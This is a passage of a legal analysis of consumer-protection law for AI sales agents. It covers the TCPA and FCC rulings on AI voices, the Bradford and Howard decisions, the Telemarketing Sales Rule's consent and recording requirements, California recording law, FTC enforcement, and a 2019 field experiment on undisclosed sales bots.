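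Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, rightly cautions that none of this is law. He also recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed holding the provider of an AI writing tool liable merely because customers could use it to deceive. Ferguson's hammer analogy fits a hacking case better than a sales chat, since nobody at Air Canada told the chatbot to misstate the refund policy. The FTC's existing powers may matter more than the speech to a business that sells through an AI agent, because the agency can prove a deceptive practice without proving intent to deceive.

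Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on March 9, 2026, that they are responsible for what an AI agent does "in the same way" as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Businesses must answer accurately about prices, products and rights, so a general notice that the AI may be wrong is unlikely to satisfy the regulator. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but it shows how the regulator intends to use its powers.

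The guidance is clearest about a retailer's own AI agent. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, written for the British consumer organisation Which?, Downes finds it much less clear who is responsible when a general assistant such as ChatGPT misdescribes a product or sends a shopper to a fraudulent seller. Such a shopper would have suffered a real loss, like Moffatt, but would have relied on a general-purpose chatbot, like Liang.

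## Consent to be called by an AI voice: the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act

In the chatbot cases, the customer started the conversation. When an AI agent phones a customer first, US federal law generally requires consent to the call itself. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) prohibits most calls in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for at least $500 without proving any loss.

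Consent to a call is separate from consent to buy. A person who sues under the TCPA can get damages and an order against further calls, but can't use it to cancel a sale. If the bicycle shop's AI agent phoned a customer without permission and she bought a helmet, the shop could owe her $500, and she would still owe the shop for the helmet. A separate federal rule on telemarketing covers the consent she gives during the call.

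### The Act and the FCC's 2024 ruling

The Act's ban has one provision for cell phones and a similar one for home lines, both with exceptions for emergencies and for calls to which the person has given "prior express consent". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the Act, can add exemptions. For example, a tax-exempt nonprofit may call a home line in a recorded voice up to three times in thirty days if it respects requests to stop. Congress stated in the Act that it imposed the ban because people find automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". An AI agent that phones without permission can therefore put its deployer in breach even if everything it says is true.

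The Act does not define "artificial or prerecorded voice". When Congress passed it in 1991, most robocalls were recordings, which a listener could not interrupt or question. An AI agent composes each sentence in reply to what it hears, so a business could argue that such a call is more like a conversation with an employee than a recording.

On February 8, 2024, the FCC confirmed that current AI technologies that generate human voices fall under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A few weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice telling them to skip the state's primary. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), usually cited as FCC 24-17, is a declaratory ruling, meaning that the agency interpreted existing law instead of making a new rule. The FCC's main reason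 was that an AI-generated voice is artificial because no person is speaking. The FCC pointed to *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), in which a federal appeals court had described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding one "originated by artificial intelligence".

The FCC also refused to exempt technology that offers "the equivalent of a live agent". It relied on its 2020 ruling on soundboards, programs that let a human operator listen to the customer and answer by playing recorded clips. The agency had decided that the Act covered these calls despite the operator's presence. It is hard to see why replacing the operator with software would take a call outside the Act.

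Nobody who commented on the FCC's plan opposed these conclusions, and 26 state attorneys general supported them. The FCC accepted that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy anyone, but thought people should choose whether to receive them.

The Act's text also supports the FCC. Congress wrote "artificial or prerecorded", so a voice can be covered without being a recording. The soundboard comparison is less persuasive, because those calls used recordings.

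### What the ruling does not require

Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) explains that the FCC neither banned AI nor required consent for using it to write text, correcting some press reports that described the ruling as a ban on AI calls. If a salesperson reads an AI-written script aloud, the voice is a person's, so the artificial-voice rule does not apply.

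The FCC did not require the caller to reveal that the voice is a machine's. Its older rules require an artificial-voice message to identify the responsible business at the start, and a marketing message to offer a way to opt out. If a bicycle shop's AI agent opens with the shop's name, it meets the identification rule even if the customer thinks she is talking to a member of staff. Some state and EU laws do require callers to disclose that the voice is artificial.

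The FCC (2024) proposed to close this gap in a notice, FCC 24-84, which it adopted on August 7, 2024, and summarized in the Federal Register that September. Callers would have to tell people that their consent covers AI-generated calls, and then disclose the use of AI at the start of each AI-generated voice call. The FCC does not appear to have issued a final rule. When it revised its robocall rules in October 2026, the main changes concerned opt-outs and fraud alerts from banks.

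### Spoken and written consent

The FCC's rules set two levels of consent for calls in an artificial voice. An informational call, such as a message that a repaired bicycle is ready, requires only "prior express consent", which a customer can give orally. A marketing call, such as an offer of 20% off helmets, requires "prior express written consent".

Mondaq's *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control Changes Definition of Consent for Robocalls* notes that the written agreement must include the customer's phone number and signature, which can be electronic. It must also clearly authorise marketing calls made with an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. This last requirement matters most for AI agents, because the customer must agree to hear from a machine, not just from the business.

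Businesses worked under the written-consent rule from October 2013. In February 2026 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it.

### Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control

Radley Bradford bought a service plan from Sovereign Pest Control of Texas and gave his cell phone number on the agreement. The company later sent him prerecorded calls reminding him to schedule an inspection before renewing the plan. He renewed four times and then sued.

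According to Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*, Bradford claimed $36,000 ($1,500 for each of 24 calls) and millions of dollars more for a proposed class of other customers. He argued that the calls were telemarketing because they encouraged him to renew, and that he had never signed the consent the FCC requires for such calls. The trial court decided that the calls were informational and ruled for the company without a trial.

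The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed with the result on February 25, 2026, but for a broader reason. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that it made no difference whether the calls were telemarketing. The Act requires "prior express consent" for both telemarketing and other calls, and the word "written" appears only in the FCC's rules. PPC Land's *Fifth Circuit rules oral consent beats FCC's written-only robocall rule* reports that the judges consulted the 1990 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* to find what "express consent" meant when Congress passed the Act. They concluded that a person could give it orally or in writing.

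The judges then had to decide whether Bradford had consented. 600 Camp's *Pest Control* (2026) quotes their reasoning that he had said he gave the company his number so that it could contact him, and had confirmed in later conversations that it could call his cell phone. Bradford argued that he had meant the number only for appointment reminders and similar information. GALA's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* reports the judges' answer that he had not mentioned any such limit when he gave the number and never objected to the calls. This is close to the objective test in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, where Zehmer's private reservation also did not count.

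The decision is convincing that consent need not be in writing, since Congress could have required written consent and did not. It is less convincing on what Bradford had agreed to, since none of the statements the judges relied on mentions a recorded voice. The Act exists because people object to hearing a machine when they answer the phone, and agreeing to be called does not clearly waive that objection. However, the exception in the Act refers to consent to the call, and Bradford had received these calls for years without complaint.

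The Fifth Circuit's view favors businesses that use AI agents. Under it, a Texan who gives a plumber her number "so you can reach me" may well have consented to marketing calls from an AI agent.

### Why the judges did not defer to the FCC

For forty years, American courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading themselves. A year later, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a TCPA case, it held that trial judges in private lawsuits do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. Holland & Knight (2026) describe *Bradford* as among the first decisions to confront the FCC's interpretations since *Loper Bright*.

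These two Supreme Court cases also affect FCC 24-17. In a private lawsuit over a call from an AI agent, a judge may find the ruling persuasive but need not follow it. The ruling would probably survive a challenge in such a lawsuit, because Congress itself used the word "artificial" in the Act. The remark in *Trim* is helpful but doesn't settle the matter, because that case was about text messages. Neither FCC 24-17 nor *Trim* decided a lawsuit over a conversational AI caller, so the first judges to hear one will have to reason from the Act.

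### Which rule applies where

The federal trial court in Maryland appears to be the first court outside the Fifth Circuit to adopt that circuit's reasoning. Mintz's *Bradford and Bradley* (2026) describes how the judge in *Bradley v. Dentalplans.com* had already approved a class action and refused to end the case early. The defendant then asked the judge to reconsider in light of the two Supreme Court decisions. On March 20, 2026, the judge held that spoken consent was enough, found that the plaintiff had given it, ruled against her and dissolved the class.

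Wernick (2026), in *Current Month (February 2026)*, a column for business lawyers, describes the federal appeals courts as divided over written consent. The division may partly reflect when the cases were decided. Judges who applied the FCC's rule before 2024 often believed they had to, so their decisions are a poor guide to how the same courts would rule now.

| Federal courts in | Marketing call in an AI voice | Informational call in an AI voice |
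|---|---|---|
| Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi | Spoken or written consent (*Bradford*, binding) | Spoken or written consent |
| Maryland | Spoken consent was enough in *Bradley*, but other judges need not follow it | Spoken or written consent |
| Most other states | Written consent under the FCC's rule, unless the judge rejects the rule | Spoken or written consent |

As GALA points out, the Fifth Circuit did not strike down the FCC's rule, so the rule still applies wherever courts have not rejected it. State courts can also hear TCPA claims, and a few states have telemarketing laws stricter than the federal one. A business that makes marketing calls nationwide would be unwise to rely on spoken consent.

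In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers reach cell phones with AI-generated voices without prior consent. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that the group's president wants political speech to have the same treatment as "package deliveries, bank accounts, and doctor's appointments", for which the FCC has made exemptions. The National Consumer Law Center urged the agency to refuse, warning in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) that deepfakes of familiar voices could spread misinformation before the November elections. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the petition, according to Token Runner.

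### Calls that customers place, and chat in writing

The TCPA restricts the person who makes the call, so the bicycle shop needs no consent under the Act when a customer phones and an AI agent answers. FCC 24-17 likewise refers to technology that "initiates any outbound telephone call". If the agent offers to ring her back when the bicycle is ready, however, the shop will be making that call and will need consent.

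A chat window on a website involves no telephone call, so the Act would not have helped Moffatt or Liang. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, treats a text message as a "call", but held in *Trim* that a "voice" has to be audible. A deployer that sells by text message therefore doesn't breach the artificial-voice rule merely because software writes the texts. The Act separately restricts messages from an automatic dialing system, but the U.S. Supreme Court limited that term in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator.

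Other protections against texts may be weakening too. Law360's *7th Circ. Says TCPA Do-Not-Call Rule Doesn't Cover Texts* reports a July 2026 decision that the Act's do-not-call restrictions cover telephone calls but not text messages. The decision is binding only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A business that wants an AI agent to contact strangers has a legal reason to have it text rather than call, although strangers can find either intrusive.

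### Calls that a person opens and an AI takes over

A sales firm could employ people to say hello and then pass each call to an AI agent. Whether this avoids the Act depends on what it means to "make" or "initiate" a call using an artificial voice. The leading case is *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on January 13, 2026.

During the 2020 presidential campaign, the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard, who lives in Arizona, a text message containing a video of Ivanka Trump. The video downloaded to his phone automatically but would not play unless he tapped it. Howard had not agreed to receive the message, and he sued for at least $500 per message on behalf of everyone who had received one like it.

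Two of the three judges ruled against him. They accepted that the text was a call and that the video contained a prerecorded voice, but held that the Act limits only the use of such a voice "to begin a call". In their view, Congress wanted to protect people from answering the phone and immediately hearing a machine. They thought a call would be lawful without prior consent if, for example, a live caller asked whether the person was willing to listen to a recorded message. If the Act also covered recorded voices played later in a call, they reasoned, a business would break the law by phoning a customer and putting her on hold to music with vocals.

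Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. She argued that the majority had in effect rewritten "to make any call using" an artificial voice as "to begin any call using" one, and that judges may not add words to a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group that had filed a brief in the case, agrees with her in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026). In *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback* (2026), Backman and Taub think the ruling is the first by a federal appeals court to draw the line so clearly.

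The majority's hold-music example is a good reason not to count every recorded sound in a call, but a weaker reason to exempt a whole sales conversation. If the human caller asks, "I have an automated assistant who can take you through the offer, is that all right?" and the customer says yes, the call fits the majority's own example, and in the western states the firm has probably complied.

The difficult case is a silent handover, in which the AI agent sounds like the human caller and the customer doesn't notice the switch. Read literally, *Howard* permits this too, since a person began the call. But the judges also relied on Howard's "voluntary engagement" with the video. If a firm transfers a customer to an AI agent without telling her, she has not chosen to engage with it, so a court could fairly distinguish the two situations. Otherwise, a firm could have a few people start the calls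 and AI agents do all the selling, and the consent requirement would have little effect.

### Can an AI agent collect the consent?

Suppose the customer phones the shop about a repair, and the AI agent that answers asks, "May we call you with an automated voice when we have special offers?" She says yes. The Act does not require a human to receive her consent. She is giving permission to the shop, and on either theory of attribution the AI agent is only how the shop receives it.

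Her "yes" is enough for informational calls nationwide and for marketing calls in the Fifth Circuit's three states. In other states, the FCC's rule requires a signature for marketing calls, but the agency accepted in 2012 that a voice recording can serve as an electronic signature. The AI agent would then have to give her the same disclosures as a written form, including that she doesn't have to agree in order to buy anything, and the shop would have to keep the recording.

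Consent must also come before the call. An AI agent cannot phone a stranger and ask for permission in its first sentence, because placing the call already required consent.

What the AI agent tells the customer limits what she consents to. Bradford lost partly because he never told the company that he wanted only reminders. If the AI agent promises "we'll only ring about your repair", the shop would struggle to argue that she had agreed to hear about helmets. An AI agent might also wrongly log "no, thanks" as agreement. The business usually has to prove consent, and an honest mistake does not excuse it from the basic $500 award, though the business may avoid a larger one.

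### Taking consent back during the call

A person who has consented to calls can later revoke that consent. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a September draft of changes the agency later adopted, explains that from 2015 people could do so "in any reasonable manner" that made their wish clear, and the caller could not require a particular method. Telling an AI agent "please don't call me again" would normally have been enough.

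New rules took effect on November 25, 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) explains that a caller may now choose one exclusive method of opting out, provided that it discloses the method clearly and conspicuously in the call or text. The options are:

- an automated opt-out by voice or key press during the call;
- a reply to a text with a standard word such as "stop" or "cancel"; or
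- a website or phone number that the caller provides for the purpose.

A caller that has not chosen a method must still accept any reasonable request. Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates* put the time limit for honoring a request at ten business days as of January 2026, and the FCC is considering whether to change it.

A customer who tells the AI agent to stop calling has probably revoked her consent if the shop has chosen a voice opt-out, but the same words may have no legal effect if it has chosen a website, even though the agent understood them. Banks and other businesses had complained that people phrase their requests in countless ways and that staff have to process the unusual ones by hand. That complaint was fair for older systems, but it is much less persuasive from a business whose AI agent can hold a sales conversation in ordinary English. The National Consumer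 Law Center supported exclusive opt-out methods, provided they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed.

The new rules also change how much an opt-out request covers. A customer who opts out in response to a marketing call ends all marketing robocalls and robotexts from that business. If she opts out in response to an informational call, the business may apply her request only to that type of message. So a person who stops payment reminders from her bank can still receive its fraud alerts.

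### Who pays: the seller, the calling firm or the AI vendor

The business selling the product often does not place the calls itself. The bicycle shop might hire a marketing firm, which rents an AI agent from a software company. The Act applies to "any person" who makes an unlawful call, so the marketing firm that places the calls is directly liable.

The FCC ruled in 2013 that a seller does not initiate a call merely because another firm makes it on the seller's behalf, but that the seller can still be liable under ordinary agency principles. The seller would be liable if the firm had actual or apparent authority to make the calls, or if the seller learned of the calls and kept the benefits, which lawyers call ratification. If the seller runs the AI agent itself, the seller makes the call.

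It is less certain whether the software company counts as a caller. In 2015 the FCC said that a person makes a call if they take the steps needed to place it physically, or are so involved in placing it that the law should treat them as having initiated it. A company that only licenses a voice model to the marketing firm probably does neither, but one whose system dials the numbers, chooses the time and composes the conversation is much closer to being a caller. It cannot easily claim to be a neutral carrier like a telephone network, which does not write what its customers say. In private lawsuits, courts may now find the 2015 ruling persuasive, like FCC 24-17, but they don't have to follow it.

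The amounts explain why all three would want a contract that settles who bears the loss. Suppose the shop has the AI agent phone 300 past customers twice each about a spring sale. They all gave their numbers when they bought a bicycle, but none signed a consent form. A court can award $500 for each unlawful call, and up to three times as much if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly:

- 600 calls at $500 each come to $300,000;
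- 600 calls at $1,500 each come to $900,000.

If the shop is in Houston and the customers gave it their numbers so that it could contact them, it may owe neither amount under *Bradford*. In a state where judges still apply the FCC's written-consent rule, the shop could owe the full amount for the same calls.

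## Consent given during a sales call: the US Telemarketing Sales Rule

Once a customer has taken an AI agent's call, the Telemarketing Sales Rule (16 CFR Part 310), a federal regulation, governs the call from the greeting to the charge to the customer's account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote it in 1995 under an act of Congress against telemarketing fraud. Most of its duties fall on the seller and the firm that handles the calls, so they apply in the same way whether a person or a program speaks to the customer.

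The rule covers sales campaigns that use the telephone and involve more than one interstate call. It does not cover sales made in a chat window or by a shop that phones only customers in its own state. The rule exempts many calls that customers place, but not an "upsell", a new offer made later in the same call. If a customer phones a bicycle shop about a repair and the AI agent then offers her a subscription, the offer counts as a separate telemarketing transaction.

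### What a seller must do before it charges anyone

The *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (eCFR, 2010) requires the caller in an outbound sales call to promptly disclose who the seller is, that the call is meant to sell something, and what kind of goods or services are on offer. Before the customer agrees to pay, the seller must also disclose the total cost, the quantity and any material restrictions. It must explain its refund policy if it gives no refunds or has mentioned refunds.

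Some offers contain a "negative option", a term that lets the seller treat a customer's silence as acceptance, as when a free trial turns into a paid subscription. For these offers, the seller must also explain that it will charge the customer unless she acts, when it will charge her, and exactly how she can prevent it.

The rule forbids misrepresenting any of these matters or the central characteristics of the product, and forbids any false or misleading statement that induces someone to pay. Neither ban requires knowledge, so if the shop's AI agent gets the cancellation terms wrong, the shop has broken the rule even if nobody there knew. Fraud is much harder to prove because it requires scienter. Knowledge does matter if the FTC asks a court for civil penalties. It also matters for a company that only supplies the AI agent, because such a company is liable for assisting a seller only if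 it gives substantial help and knows of the violations or deliberately avoids knowing.

The seller then needs the customer's "express informed consent" to the charge. The customer must agree both to pay for the goods and to pay from a particular account. This is stricter than contract law. Under the objective test in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, saying "sounds good" might be enough to make a contract, but it doesn't identify an account or clearly permit a charge. The seller could therefore have a binding contract but not yet be allowed to charge the customer.

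"Express verifiable authorization" also requires proof. It applies to direct debits from a bank account but not to ordinary credit and debit cards, which other federal laws protect. The seller can prove authorization with a signed document, an audio recording of the customer's spoken agreement, or a written confirmation mailed to the customer before the seller submits the charge.

The rule does not itself cancel a sale. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce it, and a private person can sue under the underlying act only over actual damages above $50,000. A customer with a small unauthorized charge would do better to complain to her bank, or to cancel the contract for misrepresentation if the AI agent misled her.

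### One call, from greeting to charge

Suppose the bicycle shop is in Oregon and sells a monthly box of spare parts for $18, with the first month free. On January 4 its AI agent phones a past customer in California who has agreed in writing to automated sales calls from the shop. The shop still has her bank account details from an earlier purchase. The rule calls these details "preacquired account information" because the shop could charge her without asking for the account number again. The rule's strictest conditions apply to sellers who combine such information with a free trial.

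| Point in the call | Consent is sound if the AI agent | Consent fails if the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | gives the shop's name and explains that it is selling a parts subscription | opens with a "quick check" on her bicycle and reaches the offer minutes later |
| Offer | states the $18 monthly price, the first charge on February 3 and the way to cancel | calls the box free and mentions the $18 only after she accepts |
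| She asks if she can cancel by phone | gives the shop's actual policy | answers yes, although the shop takes cancellations only on its website |
| She says "sounds good" | asks whether the shop may charge her, and to which account | treats the remark as permission |
| Choosing the account | asks her for the last four digits | reads the stored digits aloud and asks her to confirm them |
| She agrees to the charge | has recorded the call from the beginning | saves only her final "yes" |

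The fifth row is easy to get wrong. The customer must supply the digits herself, and saying "yes" when they are read to her does not count. A human salesperson can make the same mistake, but an AI agent that makes it once will probably make it on many calls. It would be sensible for the shop to script the billing questions and let the AI agent improvise only elsewhere.

Because the customer is paying from a bank account, the shop also needs verifiable authorization. The posted confirmation is not available for a free trial that relies on stored account details, so the shop must get a signature or use its recording. The recording must clearly show that she authorized the payment and that she received all of this information:

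- an accurate description of the parts box;
- the number of charges, here one a month until she cancels;
- the dates of the charges, starting on February 3;
- the amount, $18 each time;
- her name;
- the account, described well enough for her to know which one it is;
- a phone number for questions that someone answers during business hours; and
- the date of her authorization, January 4.

The customer and her bank can ask for a copy. If she paid with a credit card instead, the shop would not need this list, but it would still need the last four digits of her card number, her express agreement and a recording of the whole call.

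A seller must keep its proof of consent for five years. In *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024), its notice of that year's amendments, the FTC tightened what counts as proof when a seller asks for consent aloud. It had first proposed accepting a script as proof of what the seller asked. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that telemarketers often depart from their scripts, and that a seller could keep recordings of people saying yes with no context. The FTC agreed and now requires a recording of both the request and the answer. This reasoning is even stronger for an AI agent, which may word the question differently on every call.

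When the free month ends, the shop can charge the customer even if she says nothing more, because she agreed to that on January 4. Withdrawing her agreement is less well regulated. In 2024 the FTC declined to add rules on withdrawal to the telemarketing rule because it was preparing a broader rule on subscriptions. It adopted the broader rule that October, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 on procedural grounds. The FTC started again with its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a March notice that invites comments on whether its existing subscription rule needs amending.

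### Human operators who spoke in recorded clips

A seller needs the customer's signed agreement before it places a sales call that "delivers a prerecorded message". This requirement is separate from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's rule on artificial voices, so it still applies after *Bradford*, which accepted spoken consent under that Act. If an AI agent's speech counts as a prerecorded message, a Texas business that phones customers in other states still needs written consent. The FTC does not accept an audio recording where its rule requires writing.

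The closest precedent is the FTC's dispute over soundboards, the clip-playing programs that the FCC ruled on in 2020. The D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) recounts the history. In 2009 a telemarketer called Call Assistant asked the FTC's staff whether the new restrictions on prerecorded calls covered its soundboard. It said that a live operator heard every word the customer spoke, decided on each response and could interrupt any clip. The staff replied that the restrictions did not apply, because they were aimed at calls that turned the telephone into a one-way advertising device, and here a person was holding a two-way conversation.

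The assurances did not match how the industry used the technology. Customers complained of recorded answers that did not fit their questions, and of operators who never came on the line when asked. Some telemarketers hung up when customers asked questions. Many operators ran several conversations at once. A trade group representative told the staff that no call center would use soundboards if each operator could handle only one call, because the equipment would not pay for itself.

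On November 10, 2016, the staff withdrew the 2009 letter. They reasoned that a soundboard delivers a prerecorded message because it plays recorded audio files. They also reasoned that the clips could not substitute for the operator's own voice, because nobody can use their own voice to hold separate conversations with several people at once.

The Soundboard Association sued the Federal Trade Commission over the staff's letter. In *Soundboard Association v. United States Federal Trade Commission* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the letter as an interpretation of an existing rule and rejected a free-speech challenge. The appeals court vacated that decision in April 2018 by two votes to one. It held that the association could not challenge the letter in court because the letter expressed only the staff's opinion and the association could still ask the Commission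 itself for a ruling. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mauro and Coyle, 2019, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*).

The industry therefore lost without an appellate ruling on whether soundboard calls are prerecorded. The staff's letter binds neither the Commission nor the courts.

### Speech that an AI agent composes during the call

The literal reason for the 2016 reversal does not apply to most AI agents, because they do not play stored clips. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers both "artificial" and "prerecorded" voices, but the FTC's rule uses only the word "prerecorded" and does not define it. As of July 2026, the rule does not mention AI.

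The staff's other reason applies more strongly to AI agents than to soundboards, because an AI agent can conduct any number of calls with no person listening. Even the 2009 letter depended on a live operator who controlled the conversation. When the FTC adopted the restrictions in 2008, it refused to exempt interactive messages, explaining that a sales call intrudes far more "when there is no human being on the other end of the line".

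A seller could still point out that the 2009 letter described the forbidden calls as ones that do not allow interaction much like that with a live operator, and that a good AI agent allows such interaction. On the wording alone, the seller probably has the better argument, because speech generated during the call is hard to call prerecorded.

Arguing that an AI agent's speech is not prerecorded creates a problem under the rule's ban on abandoning calls. A telemarketer abandons a call if it does not connect the customer to a "sales representative" within two seconds of her greeting. Before 2008, this ban by itself effectively outlawed fully recorded sales calls, because the customer never reached a representative. Prerecorded calls that meet the written-consent conditions are now exempt. A seller who argues that its agent's speech is not prerecorded gives up that exemption and has to show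 that software is a sales representative, a term the rule does not define, so getting written consent is safer.

In 2024 the FTC only partly settled whether a call from an AI agent counts as a prerecorded message. Its notice of the amendments explained that "prerecorded message" includes calls that use a "digital soundboard", which it used to mean "any digital or sound technologies" that convey a spoken message to a customer. Read literally, this would cover every AI agent, but it would also cover a salesperson's headset, so the FTC almost certainly did not mean it literally. The FTC was more careful about cloned voices, which it said fall under the restrictions "to the extent that the mimic or cloning creates a prerecorded message". Elsewhere in the notice it mentioned firms that clone voices for "live and prerecorded" calls, which suggests that it regarded some calls in a cloned voice as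 live.

In its less carefully worded press release, the FTC announced that it "affirms" the rule's prohibitions on robocalls using voice cloning. Samuel Levine, the director of its consumer protection bureau, promised action against marketers who use "AI robocalls". A court would give more weight to the notice, which the Commission published with the amendments to explain them.

### Consent to the recording

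A seller that records a call to prove the customer's consent may break the law if she has not agreed to the recording. Federal law lets one party to a call record it, but about a dozen states require everyone's agreement. California's Penal Code forbids recording a confidential phone conversation, or any conversation on a cell phone, unless all parties consent, and lets the customer claim $5,000 for each violation.

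The Oregon shop cannot avoid California's law by keeping its computers in Oregon. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the state's law to calls that a brokerage in Georgia had recorded with clients in California. The court also said that a business does not break the law if it tells everyone at the start of the call that it intends to record. The AI agent should therefore announce the recording in its first sentences. If it waits until the billing question, either it will have recorded the earlier part of the call unlawfully, or it will lack the recording of the whole transaction that the FTC's rule requires for this free trial.

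An announcement that "this call is recorded" may still not be enough to establish consent if another company runs the AI agent. California separately prohibits outsiders from listening in on a call without the consent of all parties. The business is a party to its own call, but the company whose servers process the customer's words may be an outsider. Some judges have treated such a vendor as an extension of the business, like a tape recorder the business has rented. Others have asked whether the vendor is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes, which a tape recorder cannot do.

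In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's AI software for call centers had listened to and transcribed their conversations. In February 2025, a federal trial judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the suit, finding it enough at that stage to allege that Google could use the calls to improve its own AI models. In August 2025, another judge of the same court took a similar approach in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, which concerned an AI assistant that took a customer's phone order for a Domino's pizza.

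Neither decision established that the vendor broke the law, because judges assume that a claimant's allegations are true when they rule on a request to dismiss. The decisions also don't bind other judges. But they give the shop a reason to name the vendor in its opening announcement and to bar the vendor by contract from training its models on the calls. The contract might not satisfy a judge who asks what the vendor could do with the calls, but the announcement would still help, because the customer would have consented to the vendor's presence.

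The theory that lets a court attribute an AI agent's words to the shop can also help the vendor here, because if the agent is merely the shop's tool, there is no third party on the call. This describes the conversation well, but it fits poorly when the vendor keeps the recordings for itself.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In its most relevant recent case, the FTC sued Air AI, a company that sold AI callers, in August 2025, accusing it of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses about what they would earn from its products. According to the FTC (2025), Air AI advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service representatives, some buyers lost as much as $250,000, and the company rarely paid the refunds it promised.

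The FTC charged, among other things, that Air AI had broken the Telemarketing Sales Rule by misrepresenting its services, refund policies and earnings potential. The rule had long exempted most sales calls to businesses, but the 2024 amendments extended its bans on misrepresentation to those calls. The charges the FTC announced concerned what the company claimed its AI product could do for buyers, and none concerned anything an AI agent had told a customer on the phone.

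In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with an $18 million judgment, of which the defendants would pay $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. The settlement would ban them from selling business opportunities and from making misrepresentations in telemarketing. In the proposed order the FTC filed with the court, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the defendants neither admit nor deny the allegations, so the case gives no guidance on how the rule applies to an AI agent's own sales talk.

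The agency's other AI cases of the period followed the same pattern. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases that the agency had filed since April 2025 over deceptive marketing claims about AI, including the one against Air AI. These cases are easier to bring than a case about a conversation, because the advertisement is the evidence.

Complaints about the calls themselves have come from private claimants. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a proposed class action in a Texas federal court against a Michigan law firm and two affiliates. The suit alleges that they broke federal and Texas law with an AI-generated telemarketing campaign to recruit clients.

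## Sales calls that hide the AI: a field experiment and the disclosure laws

The Telemarketing Sales Rule requires a caller to name the seller, but not to say whether a person or a program is speaking. A customer can hear every required disclosure, agree to the price and the charge, and still believe she is talking to an employee. Whether this mistake weakens her consent depends largely on whether it changed her decision, and researchers have tried to measure that effect.

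### The 2019 experiment

The best-known attempt is *Frontiers*, a 2019 article in *Marketing Science* by Luo, Tong and colleagues. A financial services company in Asia phoned more than 6,200 customers with a tightly scripted offer to renew a loan. Each customer heard from either a human employee or a voice bot, chosen at random.

The experiment had six groups. Proficient employees called one, inexperienced employees called another, and the bot called the other four. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the publisher, INFORMS, these four differed in when they learned that the caller was a bot: at the beginning of the conversation, after the conversation, after buying, or never.

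The bot that never said it was a bot sold as much as the proficient employees and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed this at the start of the call, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and ended their calls sooner. They thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic than a person. The trade magazine DOCUMENT Strategy reports that when customers weren't told about the bot, it rated as well as a human worker on both, so customers seem to have been reacting to the disclosure rather than to worse service.

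DOCUMENT Strategy also reports that disclosure after the conversation had no negative effect. These customers apparently learned that the caller was a bot before deciding, since the press release lists a separate group that learned it after buying. This complicates the argument that a hidden bot spoils consent, because it suggests that knowing about the bot affected how customers listened more than whether they wanted the loan.

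The experiment took place years before chatbots built on large language models became widely used. Luo and colleagues found that customers with experience of AI reacted less badly to the disclosure, so its effect may well have shrunk since.

### Whether people can still tell

Listeners could usually identify a conversational voice system as recently as 2025. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 397 people to listen to short recorded dialogues and judge whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. Listeners took the nine AI systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems understood the conversation well, but listeners could recognize them by their rhythm and emotion. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably pass as human at least as often.

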